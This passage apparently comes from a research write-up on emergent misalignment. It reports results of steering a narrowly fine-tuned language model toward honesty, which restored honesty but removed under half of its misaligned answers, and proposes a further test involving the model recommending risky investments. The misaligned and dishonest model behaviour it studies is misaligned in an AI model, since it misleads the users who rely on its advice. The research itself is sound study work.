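| Pushed towards honesty, first method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Pushed towards honesty, second method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

The push more than restored the model's honesty, but removed only 41 to 49 per cent of the misaligned answers. If a loss of honesty had caused all the misalignment, the other answers should also have recovered fully. Loss of honesty therefore seems to be at most part of the shared cause. The partial recovery is ambiguous too, because the same push might make any model more honest and better behaved, whatever had gone wrong with it. A more direct test would be to push the model along a direction taken from the narrow training, especially if the researchers also asked it how risky the investments were. If the model still rated the risks accurately but no longer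 recommended the investments, something other than its beliefs about finance would have changed.
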